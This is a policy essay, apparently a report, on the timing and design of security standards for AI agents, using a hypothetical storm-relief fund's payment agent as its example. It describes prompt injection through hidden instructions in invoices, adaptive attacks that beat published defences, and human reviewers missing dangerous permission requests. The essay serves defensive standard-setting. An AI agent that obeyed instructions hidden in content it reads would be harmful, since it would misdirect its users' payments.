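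China has moved quickly. On 8 May three government bodies, including the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued guidelines on agents (Xinhua, *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents*, 2026). One of the guidelines' four priorities includes standards, and the wider plan is for smart terminals and AI agents to reach 70 per cent adoption by 2027 (Caixin Global, *China issues guidelines to standardize AI agent development*, 2026). The seven interface documents followed in June, and include what Cao describes as digital ID cards for agents (*AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*, 2026). In July China presented another initiative on collaboration between agents at the World AI Conference in Shanghai (Chen, *China pushes AI agent interoperability and space computing at WAIC 2026*, 2026).

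The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has been especially fast. On 31 March it published a draft guide to using "OpenClaw-type" agents and gave people until 15 April to comment, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity standard practice guidelines for deployment and use of openclaw-type intelligent agents* (2026). OpenClaw, a platform for running agents that act on a user's behalf, had become popular only in late January. TC260 issued the final guide on 1 July under a title that refers to "intelligent agents" in general (USITO, *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*). A standard named after one product can become outdated within months, but TC260's change of title shows that a committee can correct this quickly.

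The guide calls for a security assessment before an organisation uses an agent, hardening before deployment, strict control of permissions and secure erasure of data when the agent is retired. MLex's *China issues new guidelines on deployment, use of AI agents* (2026) describes these as requirements. But the preface to another guide in the series, TC260's *网络安全标准实践指南* (2026), says such guides offer practical guidance on standards, so they are not themselves laws. On 29 July TC260 released two more drafts, on AI browsers and on interaction between agents, again with two weeks for comments (USITO's *TC260 Released Two Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guidelines* (2026)).

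China's influence abroad is harder to judge. According to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026), a Chinese regulator said in November that the country had led the development of 78 international AI standards, 29 of them foundational and 49 for particular sectors. The figure covers AI in general, and it doesn't show how many organisations use the standards. *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers agents specifically. It is a draft security benchmark with 55 metrics that a team from China Mobile submitted to the IETF. Anyone can submit such a draft, and it has no official status unless the IETF takes it further.

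Collingridge thought that competition, including between countries, made technology harder to steer. Genus and Stirling explain that rivals tend to concentrate on perfecting one path and stop looking critically at the alternatives. A race to publish a standard could therefore produce a worse one. The fear of losing ground can also be an argument against strict rules. Anthropic, for example, warns that overly restrictive approaches could favour countries that care less about security.

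## The case for waiting

Much of the case for waiting comes from responses to CAISI's January request for information on agent security. More than 930 organisations and individuals had commented by the March deadline, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive. Wallsten and Oh Lam counted more than 80 of the comments as substantive. The groups that urged caution mostly objected to mandates and detailed designs, and hardly any opposed standards altogether.

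### What the filings oppose

TechNet (2026), a network of technology executives, warned that rigid or premature mandates "could freeze security approaches in place" before anyone knows which techniques work best. It said developers are still discovering many of the most effective safeguards by deploying agents and attacking them in tests.

Two other trade associations took similar positions, CCIA (2026) for computer and communications companies and the Consumer Technology Association (2026) for the wider technology industry. *CEI Comments on NIST's Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026), by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market research group, barely discusses technical standards. It is mostly about antitrust law and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision.

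| Organisation | What it opposes | What it wants |
|---|---|---|
| TechNet | Rigid or premature mandates, prescribed architectures | Open standards for agent identity, shared security tests, research on common log formats |
| CCIA | "Overly prescriptive or blanket" regulation | Required safety outcomes, standardised tests, human confirmation of high-impact actions |
| Consumer Technology Association | Prescriptive technical approaches | Voluntary, flexible frameworks that NIST develops with industry |
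| Competitive Enterprise Institute | A rigid regulatory framework | Sandboxes, and clearer antitrust rules for companies that cooperate on AI security |

None of the four opposes all standards. CCIA's position on payments is close to Oklahoma's, since it gives financial transfers as an example of where people should concentrate their oversight.

Cybersecurity Dive points out that NIST is not a regulator and that the Trump administration dislikes prescriptive rules on AI security. The groups were therefore partly arguing against mandates that the administration was not planning. They still had reason to worry, because agencies can copy voluntary text into contracts.

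These trade groups also have money at stake. TechNet and CCIA represent companies that build agents, and the Consumer Technology Association writes standards itself and recommended one of its own, CTA-2114, in its filing. That is a good reason to check their claims, but the companies that build agents know a lot about how fast the designs are changing. The American Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute, which represent likely buyers of agents, asked for much the same thing. They wanted "voluntary and technology-agnostic" guidance with practical examples, although banks have their own reasons to prefer light rules.

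### How people supervise agents in practice

Anthropic makes the most detailed technical argument for waiting, based partly on data about how people use its coding agent. Experienced users let the agent act without individual approval about twice as often as new users did, but they also interrupted it more often. They had moved from checking each action in advance to watching the work and stepping in. A committee might reasonably have expected them to pay more attention to permission requests and interrupt less. Under a standard that measured oversight by counting approvals, these users would have appeared careless.

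This example shows that a plausible requirement can turn out to be wrong, but it may not apply to the storm fund. A programmer can usually undo a bad edit, whereas Ortiz can't easily get a payment back. More interruptions also don't prove that experienced users catch more mistakes. Anthropic says no single company's users are representative and wants other companies to publish similar data.

Rules are even harder to write for systems with several agents. If the fund's main agent asks a second agent to check invoices, and the second calls a third, should the third receive the first agent's credentials? Anthropic says the right answer depends heavily on how the developer arranges the agents, and developers are trying many arrangements.

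Some of these arrangements improve security. The fund could have one agent read invoices from strangers and pass only the amount and the address to the agent that prepares payments. Hidden instructions in an invoice would then never reach the second agent. But Oklahoma puts any agent that creates or manages other agents at level 5. If the fund added an invoice reader to a simple level 2 agent, the whole system might move to level 5, which would require a threat model and the chief information officer's approval. The standard could therefore discourage a safer design.

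The best reply is that simple controls, such as a cap on total payments, work whether the fund runs one agent or five. Anthropic itself says the most useful question is how much damage a compromised agent could do. TechNet asks for room to experiment, but it also accepts that companies can't add security as an afterthought. Those positions are consistent only if companies put some basic limits in place first.

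### The two elephants

A well-known graph of when to write standards shows activity around a new technology as two humps over time. The first is a burst of research, and the second is a later burst of investment as companies build products. The best time to write a standard is in the dip between them. During the first burst, people don't understand the technology well enough to write a good standard. By the second, companies have spent so much on their own designs that they ignore a new standard. If the two bursts come too close together, there isn't enough time between them to write a good one.

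Andrew Tanenbaum's textbook *Computer Networks* popularized the picture as "the apocalypse of the two elephants" and credited the name to David Clark, the Internet's chief protocol architect for most of the 1980s. Clark lists the phrase on an MIT web page with the comment "I never said that".

Clark did talk about elephants in 1992, but he was making a different point. According to Bradner's *Internet architecture* (2006), he urged the IETF's engineers to deal with "distant elephants" such as security and addressing, problems that looked far away but would eventually arrive. His metaphor therefore supports acting early more than waiting.

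For AI agents, both bursts seem to be happening at once, so there may be no dip to wait for. Anthropic describes a period of "active experimentation with many different paradigms", and also says that companies are already building the infrastructure for widespread use. If a committee waits for the research to slow down, most large companies may have chosen their designs by then. TechNet wants to wait until the field has identified the best techniques, but doesn't explain how anyone would know when it has.

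According to Web Summit Qatar's *AI, gen AI and the Agentic AI gold rush*, Arnaud Taddei of the ITU called it imperative to start standardising agents during the research stage. He accepted that this might stifle innovation, but said incompatible products could waste billions of dollars. His study group had 40 standards under development.

The picture works better for individual parts of an agent than for agents as a whole. The research burst in access control ended long ago, so a standard that requires spending limits and separate logins is hardly early. Delegation between agents is still in the middle of its research burst. The picture is also only a sketch, so a committee can't use it to choose a date for a standard.

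Clark's experience with the Internet supports some caution about what early designers can know. In his draft book *Designs for an Internet* (2016), Clark recalls that the original designers thought the network needed a single, global set of addresses, which it didn't. According to the Internet Governance Project's review of Clark's work, they thought about security mainly as keeping messages secret between people who trusted each other. A security standard based on that view would have done little about spam. In Woods's *What the Internet Can Teach Us About AI* (2026), Clark says an economist complained to him in 1995 that he had botched the Internet's protocols for routing money, meaning that he hadn't designed any.

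### Slow committees and fast releases

ISO usually takes about three years to develop a standard, while developers can redesign an agent in months. Suppose, for example, that a committee had begun work when Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol in late 2024, and had based its logging requirements on the protocol's own logging feature. The standard would be due in late 2027, but the protocol's maintainers could remove the feature as early as July of that year. Agencies would then have to comply with a standard that relied on a removed feature.

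Tests can also go out of date because suppliers keep changing their agents. TechNet therefore warns against "static compliance" and recommends continuous evaluation. Developers would test an agent before launch, retest it for known weaknesses after each change, attack it periodically and monitor it for new kinds of failure.

A committee can deal with much of this through careful drafting. It can require a record of every payment without naming the feature that produces the record, and it can require new tests whenever the model changes. Some standards bodies, such as China's TC260, are also much faster than ISO. TC260 finished its guide to agents three months after the draft.

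But setting standards quickly has drawbacks. Slides from Clark's 1992 talk, transcribed in BMann Consulting's *Rough Consensus And Running Code*, contrast a quick process that can "keep up with reality" with a slow one that will "leave time to think". A large company with a standards department can manage TC260's two-week comment period, but a small one might not hear about the draft in time.

Fast adoption also doesn't prove that a design is good. Standards Law's *Practice And Reflection* describes a move towards "code-first" standards, where open-source software becomes the standard instead of following a written one. It treats MCP as an example and says the developers should have written a specification using normal standards practice. A written specification helps outsiders tell which of the software's behaviours are deliberate and which are accidents they shouldn't rely on.

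### False assurance

A poor standard can be worse than none if it leads people to trust an agent too much. This can happen even when the standard makes the agent safer.

Suppose the storm fund limits a new agent to $5,000 of payments a day. The fund thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody will hijack the agent during the year and steal one day's limit. The expected loss is:

0.10 × 5,000 = $500

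The agent then earns a certificate, and the controls it needs for this halve the chance of a hijacking. The fund is reassured and raises the daily limit to $100,000:

0.05 × 100,000 = $5,000

The agent is half as likely to be a victim, but the expected loss is ten times as large. The fund might still think the higher limit is worthwhile, because the agent can now settle many more claims. The danger is that the fund believes the certificate makes the higher limit safe.

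Current tests could easily give a buyer too much confidence. Anthropic says existing benchmarks for agent security tend to test models in isolation, against artificial attacks and in unrealistic settings. Real attackers also adapt to whatever defence a model has, and the highly successful attacks that Wallsten and Oh Lam mention in their summary were adaptive. An agent could therefore resist the hidden text in every invoice in a fixed test and still obey a fraudster who keeps rewriting that text until it works.

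Older software standards had a similar problem. *Time and Place for Standards*, an article in the engineering magazine ACM Queue, calls the standards for the database language SQL and the Unix family of operating systems little more than "meaningless check-box requirements" because neither provided for tests of whether different products worked together. Network protocols such as TCP/IP avoided this because products that didn't work together would have been useless. Security standards for agents lack this natural check, since an insecure agent can work well until somebody attacks it.

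This is a serious argument against pass-or-fail certificates, but a weak one against standards in general. Without a standard, the fund would have to rely on the supplier's brochure, which can also create false confidence. CCIA calls the lack of standardised testing a significant barrier to adoption, even though it thinks methods for evaluating agents are in their infancy. The results of a useful early test would show buyers which attacks were tried and how many succeeded, without labelling the agent "secure".

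### Small firms and the price of an identity

Complying with a standard usually takes a larger share of a small company's revenue than of a large one's, as the CMMC figures show. A standard can also favour companies whose products already match it. Wallsten and Oh Lam don't consider this a major problem yet. The respondents' products range from models to cloud services and identity software, and no part of the market is concentrated enough for one company's preferences to define the standard.

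TechNet shares some of ACT's concern for small developers. It worries that "pay to play" schemes for agent identity could shut out start-ups and open-source projects if websites and agencies accepted only agents with an expensive certificate or an entry in a private register. Anthropic has a related concern about companies that control traffic between agents and websites. If these companies block or charge every agent that identifies itself, honest developers lose out and others have a reason to disguise their agents.

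Waiting may not prevent any of this, because companies can set up private identity schemes without an official standard. The longer governments wait, the more websites may come to depend on those schemes. TechNet itself proposes an open standard that lets agents voluntarily present signed credentials. Two industry coalitions have asked NIST for something similar, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*. They want a standard way to tie an agent to the person who authorised it, because existing bot-detection systems mostly try to block automation and can't recognise an agent that has permission.

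Some of the groups that warn most strongly against premature mandates want a shared standard for agent identity, which makes identity a difficult case for anyone who wants to wait.

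## Proposals for provisional and performance-based standards

TechNet wants an open standard for agent identity and also room to experiment. Both are possible if the standard is easy to change. People who take this middle position disagree about how to make it so. Some would add agents to documents that organisations already use, or specify results instead of designs. Others would publish texts they expect to rewrite, or wait for working software and standardise that.

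### Adapting existing controls

According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, the most common request to CAISI was to extend existing frameworks, which Hitachi and two trade associations, ITI and USTelecom, also supported. TechNet and the two banking associations also asked NIST to put its advice on agents into existing publications, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Riggs and colleagues found widespread agreement that basic cybersecurity principles still apply to agents but need adapting.

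An overlay is one way to adapt security controls to a particular kind of system. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53, 2020) describes its controls as "flexible and customizable". Each control has a code, a short requirement and a discussion of how to apply it. Some also have a blank for the organisation to fill in, such as how often to scan for weaknesses. People writing an overlay pick the controls that matter for their kind of system, and can then reword a requirement, fill in a blank or add to the discussion.

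One example is control AC-6, Least Privilege, which limits access to what a task needs. In January, NIST (2026) showed how it might adapt this control for predictive AI, such as a system that forecasts when a machine will break down. NIST has not published a version for agents, so the last column below is invented.

| Part of the overlay | NIST's draft for predictive AI | Possible version for the storm fund's agent |
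|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Assumption | Access control may be part of an organisation-wide system | The fund can issue a separate login to each agent |
| When it applies | Throughout the system's life | Throughout the agent's life, with new permissions for each claim |
| Added discussion | Organisations consider separate identities for training pipelines and other services, each with access only to specific data | The agent can read the property register and payment history. It can pay only with a token for one approved payment. A second agent never gets more access than the first |
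| Attacks it addresses | Codes from NIST's taxonomy of attacks | Prompt injection |

An auditor who has checked AC-6 for years would know where this fits and what evidence to ask for. If developers change how agents work, NIST can rewrite the discussion without changing the requirement. Another control, on vulnerability scanning, leaves the timing open, and NIST's draft specifies that organisations should scan when they deploy the system, after significant changes to the model, and at intervals that depend on the risk.

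The October practices from NIST, NSA and CISA give a rough idea of how far existing controls apply to agents. Nine of the ten technical measures in the first practice cite existing guidance, mostly NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. The exception is giving agents instructions that clearly state the scope and limits of their task, a measure ordinary software doesn't need. But a citation shows only that a related control exists, and that control may be too weak for an agent.

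The overlays for agents are a long way off. NIST plans five volumes, with agents last. It meant to publish drafts of the first two by the end of June 2026 and finish the series in 2027 if resources allowed. But on 20 October the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed the January outline as the newest draft. It described the overlays for single agents and for groups of agents only as "proposed use cases". NIST builds overlays by matching known attacks to controls, and it released the agent-focused edition of its attack taxonomy only in November, as a draft. NIST also lists updating its incident response guidelines, SP 800-61, as future work.

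Overlays will also help some organisations more than others. NIST assumes in its draft that users already have a cybersecurity programme and the catalogue's "moderate" set of controls, which is meant for systems whose failure would do serious harm. A federal agency probably has both, but a ten-person company that sells agents to the storm fund may have neither.

### One requirement written two ways

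TechNet wants NIST to specify what agents must achieve and leave the design to developers. It compares this to aviation, where regulators moved from restrictive, uniform waivers to rules that depend on how complex an operation is and how safe it has proved. TechNet doesn't name the rules it has in mind, but a clear example is the US Federal Aviation Administration's 2017 rewrite of its design rules for small aeroplanes. Those rules now mostly state the required results, and manufacturers can show that they comply by following detailed standards from ASTM, a private standards body, which are easier to update than the rules themselves.

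For agents, TechNet suggests objectives such as preventing unauthorised use of tools, keeping actions auditable and making rollback effective. Agents that move money would face stricter requirements than agents that draft marketing copy. If attackers improved, NIST could raise a target without making every developer adopt the same new design.

Suppose the storm fund wants protection against hidden instructions in invoices. A prescriptive requirement might be:

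> The agent that reads invoices must have no access to the payments system. It may pass on only an address and an amount.

A performance-based requirement might be:

> Hidden instructions in an invoice must cause an unauthorised payment request in no more than 1 in 10,000 attempts.

An inspector could check compliance with the first standard in an afternoon by reading the agents' permissions. But the standard rules out other designs that might work just as well, and it wouldn't prevent an obvious attack. Hidden text in an invoice could cause the agent reading it to report $480 instead of $180, because that agent is allowed to pass on amounts.

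The performance-based version covers that attack and allows any design, but the fund needs a test for it. An agent that failed exactly 1 time in 10,000 would have this chance of resisting 30,000 attacks in a row:

(1 − 0.0001)^30,000 ≈ 5%

So the fund would need about 30,000 attacks without a failure to be reasonably confident. A computer can run that many, but choosing them is much harder because no agreed set covers what real attackers will try. TechNet wants standards to depend on measured results, yet it calls evaluation one of the "most important and underdeveloped areas in agent security". NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* puts specific test methods in an appendix, partly because some of them are immature.

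The State of Oklahoma requires a result from AI agents without setting a test or pass mark for it. Agencies must make their agents treat outside content as data and never as instructions, and nothing in that content may expand what an agent is allowed to do. The state also adds two duties that an auditor can check. The approval documents must identify the safeguards against prompt injection, and the agency must monitor for injection attempts.

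Performance-based standards work much better for a requirement to suspend an agent within 10 seconds, which a tester can time, than for a requirement to resist prompt injection.

A standard can also list accepted designs while allowing others that meet the same requirement. Under Australia's building code, a builder can follow a listed design that is "deemed to satisfy" the requirement, or prove that a different design meets it. For a requirement on prompt injection, an agent standard could list a separate invoice reader, with a check on the amount, as one accepted design. Small suppliers would have a clear design to follow, and a supplier with a better idea would have to provide evidence that it works. Until the tests improve, this is probably the most practical way to write such a requirement, provided somebody keeps the list up to date.

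### Review dates and zero drafts

Some standards bodies accept that their text will go out of date and plan for it. NIST, NSA and CISA labelled their October practices version 1.0 and expect new technical solutions to "continue to reshape the details of implementation".

Oklahoma has to be more careful, because its standard is binding. The state reviews it yearly but can amend it at any time, and agencies must comply with an amendment once the state publishes it. The state's central services agency, OMES (2023), set the same yearly review for its earlier general AI standard and revised it in February 2024, seven months after it took effect.

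NIST's "zero drafts" are provisional in another way, because NIST writes them for somebody else to finish. NIST began the pilot project in March 2025 to deal with two complaints: AI standards take too long, and too few kinds of people help to write them. The process has five steps:

1. NIST proposes topics and asks the public which matter most.
2. It publishes a concept paper on each chosen topic.
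3. After comments, it writes a full draft.
4. It revises the draft through further rounds of comment.
5. It submits the result to a standards body, which can change it.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) commended the process and said voluntary standards have the flexibility that fast-moving technology needs.

The first full draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), came out in July and describes what developers should publish about their datasets and models. NIST will send the final version to the committee that represents the United States in SC 42, the ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI. After that, NIST doesn't expect to maintain the document and will be "just one voice among many".

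NIST took 16 months to reach a first draft, and the formal process hasn't started. Even if the head start cut ISO's usual three years to two, the standard would arrive in about 2029.

It also wouldn't cover agents, which count as whole AI systems. Amironesei and Dunietz left whole systems out because documentation practices for them are less mature and there is too little literature to build on. The second pilot topic is testing, but NIST plans only a general framework for it. Zero drafts are a sensible way to start a standard on a well-studied subject, and NIST has so far kept to such subjects, which excludes the storm fund's agent.

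### Running code first

Engineers at the IETF have long preferred to build something and see whether it works before standardising it, an approach they call "running code". To reach the IETF's highest level, a specification needs wide and successful use and at least two independent implementations that work together. Requiring two implementations exposes vague wording early, because teams that read the same sentence differently will build products that don't connect.

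The Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation takes a similar approach. It started in December 2025 with three projects that developers were already using: MCP, Block's agent software goose, and AGENTS.md, OpenAI's format for giving instructions to coding agents. MCP's maintainers don't treat a proposed change as final until somebody has built a working version. The foundation also hosts an industry working group on agent governance, which Mallah says the Future of Life Institute has joined.

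In 2025 the IETF set up a working group, Web Bot Auth, on how agents identify themselves to websites. An automated program signs each request with a secret key, and the website uses a matching public key to check which company runs the program. Cloudflare, which protects websites, and OpenAI were using an early version before the IETF had agreed on a standard. The method is close to the voluntary signed credentials that TechNet proposed. It would help the storm fund recognise a request from a known company's agent, but it wouldn't prove that a resident had authorised the claim. The IETF's OAuth group is working on part of that problem with Transaction Tokens.

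Running code helps less with record-keeping and permissions, because a product with no record of who approved a payment still works. In early 2026, the market research firm Forrester described the result in *Agent Control Planes Still Need A Robust Standards Stack*. It reported that MCP had several million downloads a month, but that there was no mature, portable way to describe an agent's identity, permissions and spending limits, and no common format for changing those limits. If the storm fund withdrew its agent's access to payments, it would need custom code to pass that decision to each platform the agent used.

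In *Towards an Agent-First Web*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) similarly complain that protocol groups treat how agents connect as separate from other questions, such as who pays for the web pages that agents read.

Forrester still advises companies to adopt OpenTelemetry's unfinished conventions for agents now. It expects adding the instrumentation later to cost far more than keeping up with changes to the conventions. That is plausible for logs, because a company can usually rename a field later but can't recover a record it never made.

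### A simple model of setting now or waiting

The choice between an early standard and a later one depends on four quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the early design proves wrong
- *S*, the cost of switching to another design
- *h*, the harm each year without a standard
- *t*, the number of years spent waiting.

In the simplest version, setting a standard now costs *p* × *S* on average, and waiting costs *h* × *t*. Suppose a state is thinking of requiring one identity scheme for all its agents. There is a 40 per cent chance that the scheme is wrong, and switching would cost $100 million. Without a scheme, untraceable mistakes and fraud cost $15 million a year, and the right design will be clear in two years. In millions of dollars:

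- Setting now: 0.4 × 100 = 40
- Waiting: 15 × 2 = 30

Waiting is cheaper by $10 million. If switching cost only half as much, the answer would change:

- Setting now: 0.4 × 50 = 20
- Waiting: 15 × 2 = 30

The two options cost the same when switching costs $75 million.

The middle proposals are meant to change these quantities. Overlays, performance-based requirements and planned reviews mostly reduce *S*. Running code reduces *p* because developers find some mistakes before anyone writes the standard, but the harm continues while they do.

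The model favours waiting by assuming that the delay reveals the right design. If the later standard still had a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, and switching cost $100 million, waiting would cost 30 + 10 = $40 million, the same as setting the standard now. The model also favours setting it now by assuming that an early standard prevents all the harm. If it prevented only half the harm over the two years, setting it now would cost an extra $15 million. Even with cheap switching, the total would be $35 million, more than the $30 million cost of waiting.

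A state could reasonably dispute every one of these numbers, but two people who disagree about timing can use the model to find which number they disagree about. They may also find that the best timing differs between parts of the same standard. A spending limit, for example, has a low *p* and a low *S*, so there is little reason to wait before setting one.

### Constant revision and permanent drafts

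Planned revision costs money. If the state revised its identity scheme once a year for two years, and each revision cost suppliers $6 million, setting the standard now would cost $32 million ($20 million + $12 million) even with cheap switching. Waiting would then be slightly better. The burden would again be heaviest for small suppliers.

Contracts make this worse. If the storm fund copies the 2026 text into a three-year contract and the state amends the standard in 2027, the fund has to follow the new text while its supplier has promised only to meet the old one, and somebody has to pay for the difference. The contract could require the supplier to cover the cost of small changes and both sides to renegotiate large ones, but a supplier that can't predict the changes will charge more.

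Fixed dates and longer notice would help. MCP's maintainers gave developers a year before the logging feature could be removed. Oklahoma gave agencies 90 days to deal with agents that were already running, but it promises no notice of future amendments. It would also help to keep a small core of requirements and let people extend it through "profiles", as Amironesei and Dunietz suggest. With a similar structure, the payment rules in an agent standard could change without affecting a supplier whose agent only books roof inspections.

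The opposite danger is that nobody revises a provisional standard. The IETF used to tell developers to treat a "Proposed Standard" as immature. Yet TLS 1.2, which encrypted much of the world's web traffic for years, never rose above that level. This did little harm, because engineers kept working on TLS and published a better version in 2018. But it shows that people will build on a provisional text if it's useful.

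If that happened to the state's identity scheme, switching might cost $100 million again instead of $50 million. With the original numbers and no revision costs, setting the standard now would still be better than waiting if the chance of this were below one half. The chance could be higher if, as Wallsten and Oh Lam expect, voluntary standards become binding in practice and lock in their effects on competition.

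A review date offers limited protection, because a busy official can just reread the text and change the date. An expiry date is stronger. An ISO Publicly Available Specification lasts no more than six years, after which ISO must convert it into another type of document or withdraw it. Six years is too long for agents, but a committee could choose two.

A standard that expired while the committee was still arguing would leave agencies with no rule at all, so it would be safer to let only the prescribed designs expire. The storm fund would then still have to keep its agent from making unauthorised payments, but it could stop using a separate invoice reader if nobody was willing to defend that design again.

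## Whether enough is known to write requirements that work

If a standard's prescribed designs expire after two years, somebody has to decide which ones worked well enough to renew. The evidence for that decision is uneven. Engineers know a lot about limiting what a program can access, but much less about whether a clerk like Ortiz, who has 400 payments a day to approve, would catch the bad ones.

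### Do people catch bad requests?

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked for the user's permission before running most commands. Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users accepted 93 per cent of these requests, and later put the figure at 97 per cent in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These figures do not prove that people approve requests without reading them, since most requests are probably harmless.

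A better test is to plant a bad request and see who refuses it. For the August announcement, a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not why. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Ortiz would reach 50 requests an eighth of the way through the day's payments.

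Anthropic published these results to support replacing most manual approvals with an automated check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers were also working on code that wasn't theirs, so a careless approval had no consequences for them. A clerk who answers for public money might do better. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The automated check had earlier let through 17 per cent of 52 risky actions from real work.

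People caught more in a simpler setting. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people without software backgrounds as they supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages. Participants who approved each action separately blocked about 60 per cent of those seven.

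Another group in the experiment set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money. They blocked only about 40 per cent of the unrequested actions. Most of their rules were "ask", and they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions the assistant asked about. This raises a mild concern about Oklahoma's action authority envelopes, because an official can approve limits that still leave all the hard decisions to a clerk. However, an envelope can include a dollar limit, which Yan's rules couldn't.

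What the reviewer sees also seems to matter a great deal. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Some requests looked fine on their own but broke the user's original instructions because of something the agent had done earlier. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
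|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from rearranging it could be chance. Even with the best screen, volunteers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. Half of the requests they saw were unsafe, so they were expecting trouble in a way that Ortiz wouldn't be. The best screen would also take 3 hours 41 minutes of Ortiz's day, compared with 1 hour 49 minutes for the short description. A requirement that a person must approve each payment therefore leaves out much of what makes approval useful if it doesn't specify what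 that person sees.

Attention may also fade over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent. Comments per review fell by 22 per cent from the first tenth of the reviews to the last. Over the same months, approval of code written by people fell. Yu and colleagues suspect habituation, but they did not measure whether the agents' code was improving, which would justify some of the extra approvals.

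People's confidence is a poor guide to whether they have checked an agent's work properly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced defects without visible signs of failure. They were often highly confident even when they missed these defects.

Many users stop reviewing what agents do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports about agents and people's files, and user review was a factor in 105. In 80 of those, users had turned on automatic approval. In 31, some of them also among the 80, prompts showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. Some agents offer a "don't ask again" button, but *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cautions that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than what the user wants.

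This is consistent with long-standing research on automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's cue instead of looking for oneself. In 1999 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flying task. Students without a computer aid responded correctly to 97 per cent of a set of important events. Students with an aid that was usually right, but failed to flag those events, responded correctly to 59 per cent. In 2012 Felt and colleagues found that only 17 per cent of people installing an Android app paid attention to the screen listing its permissions.

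Agents should probably ask people fewer questions and show them more each time. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans that the agent presents, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Users may have more to disagree with in a plan, but they are at least reading it. Warnings can also help. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested 303 people with agents that an attacker had turned against them, and found that the effective warnings interrupted the work and took little effort to check.

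### Where the 90 per cent figure comes from

Several filings to CAISI cited attacks that beat defences more than 90 per cent of the time. The figure comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which tested 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. The developers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but they had usually tested against a fixed list of old attacks or a weak automated attack.

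Nasr and colleagues let the attacker adapt to each defence, using several kinds of automated search and a competition with more than 500 people. The attacks' success rate then rose above 90 per cent against most of the defences.

The figure comes from tests of particular defences, one at a time, against attackers with plenty of computing power, so it doesn't mean that nine out of ten hidden instructions work on an agent in ordinary use. Standards writers should treat it as strong evidence that a fixed test can make a weak defence look good.

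Newer tests show the same gap. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), seven agents did 1,024 web tasks that contained attacks. The original attacks succeeded on 0.49 to 4 per cent of tasks, depending on the agent. When the attacker could revise the attack, with up to 64 attempts per task, success rose to 31 to 95 per cent. The most resistant agent used Anthropic's Sonnet 5. It gave the attacker's chosen answer in about 41 per cent of the tasks where that was the goal, but made the change the attacker wanted in only about 8 per cent of the tasks where the goal was to change something. The second figure is more relevant to the storm fund's worry about payments.

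The strongest recent test is Google DeepMind's *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), in which a group of AI agents worked together on attacks in 100 scenarios. The best defender, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted the attacks in 87 scenarios when the attackers had 150 attempts and in 66 when they had up to 320. When weaker Gemini models ran the attack, it resisted in all 100 scenarios over 150 attempts. An unchanged agent could therefore pass a test this year and fail it next year, because attackers will have better models.

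Kurakin and colleagues showed that even the best model sometimes obeys the wrong instructions. They turned off the defences outside the model and gave the attackers harmless goals, so their results don't predict how many frauds would succeed.

Other recent numbers look much more reassuring:

- In a public competition, 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models, and about 3 per cent succeeded. The rate for individual models ranged from 0.5 to 8.5 per cent, according to Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*
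- An outside company tested three Claude models for Anthropic with the automated check turned on. It ran 72 attack scenarios 10 times each, and no attack succeeded. But it had developed the attacks against an older model.

These results are compatible with the worse ones because the competition's rate is per attempt, and a determined attacker makes many attempts. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5. Attacks on it succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with a hundred.

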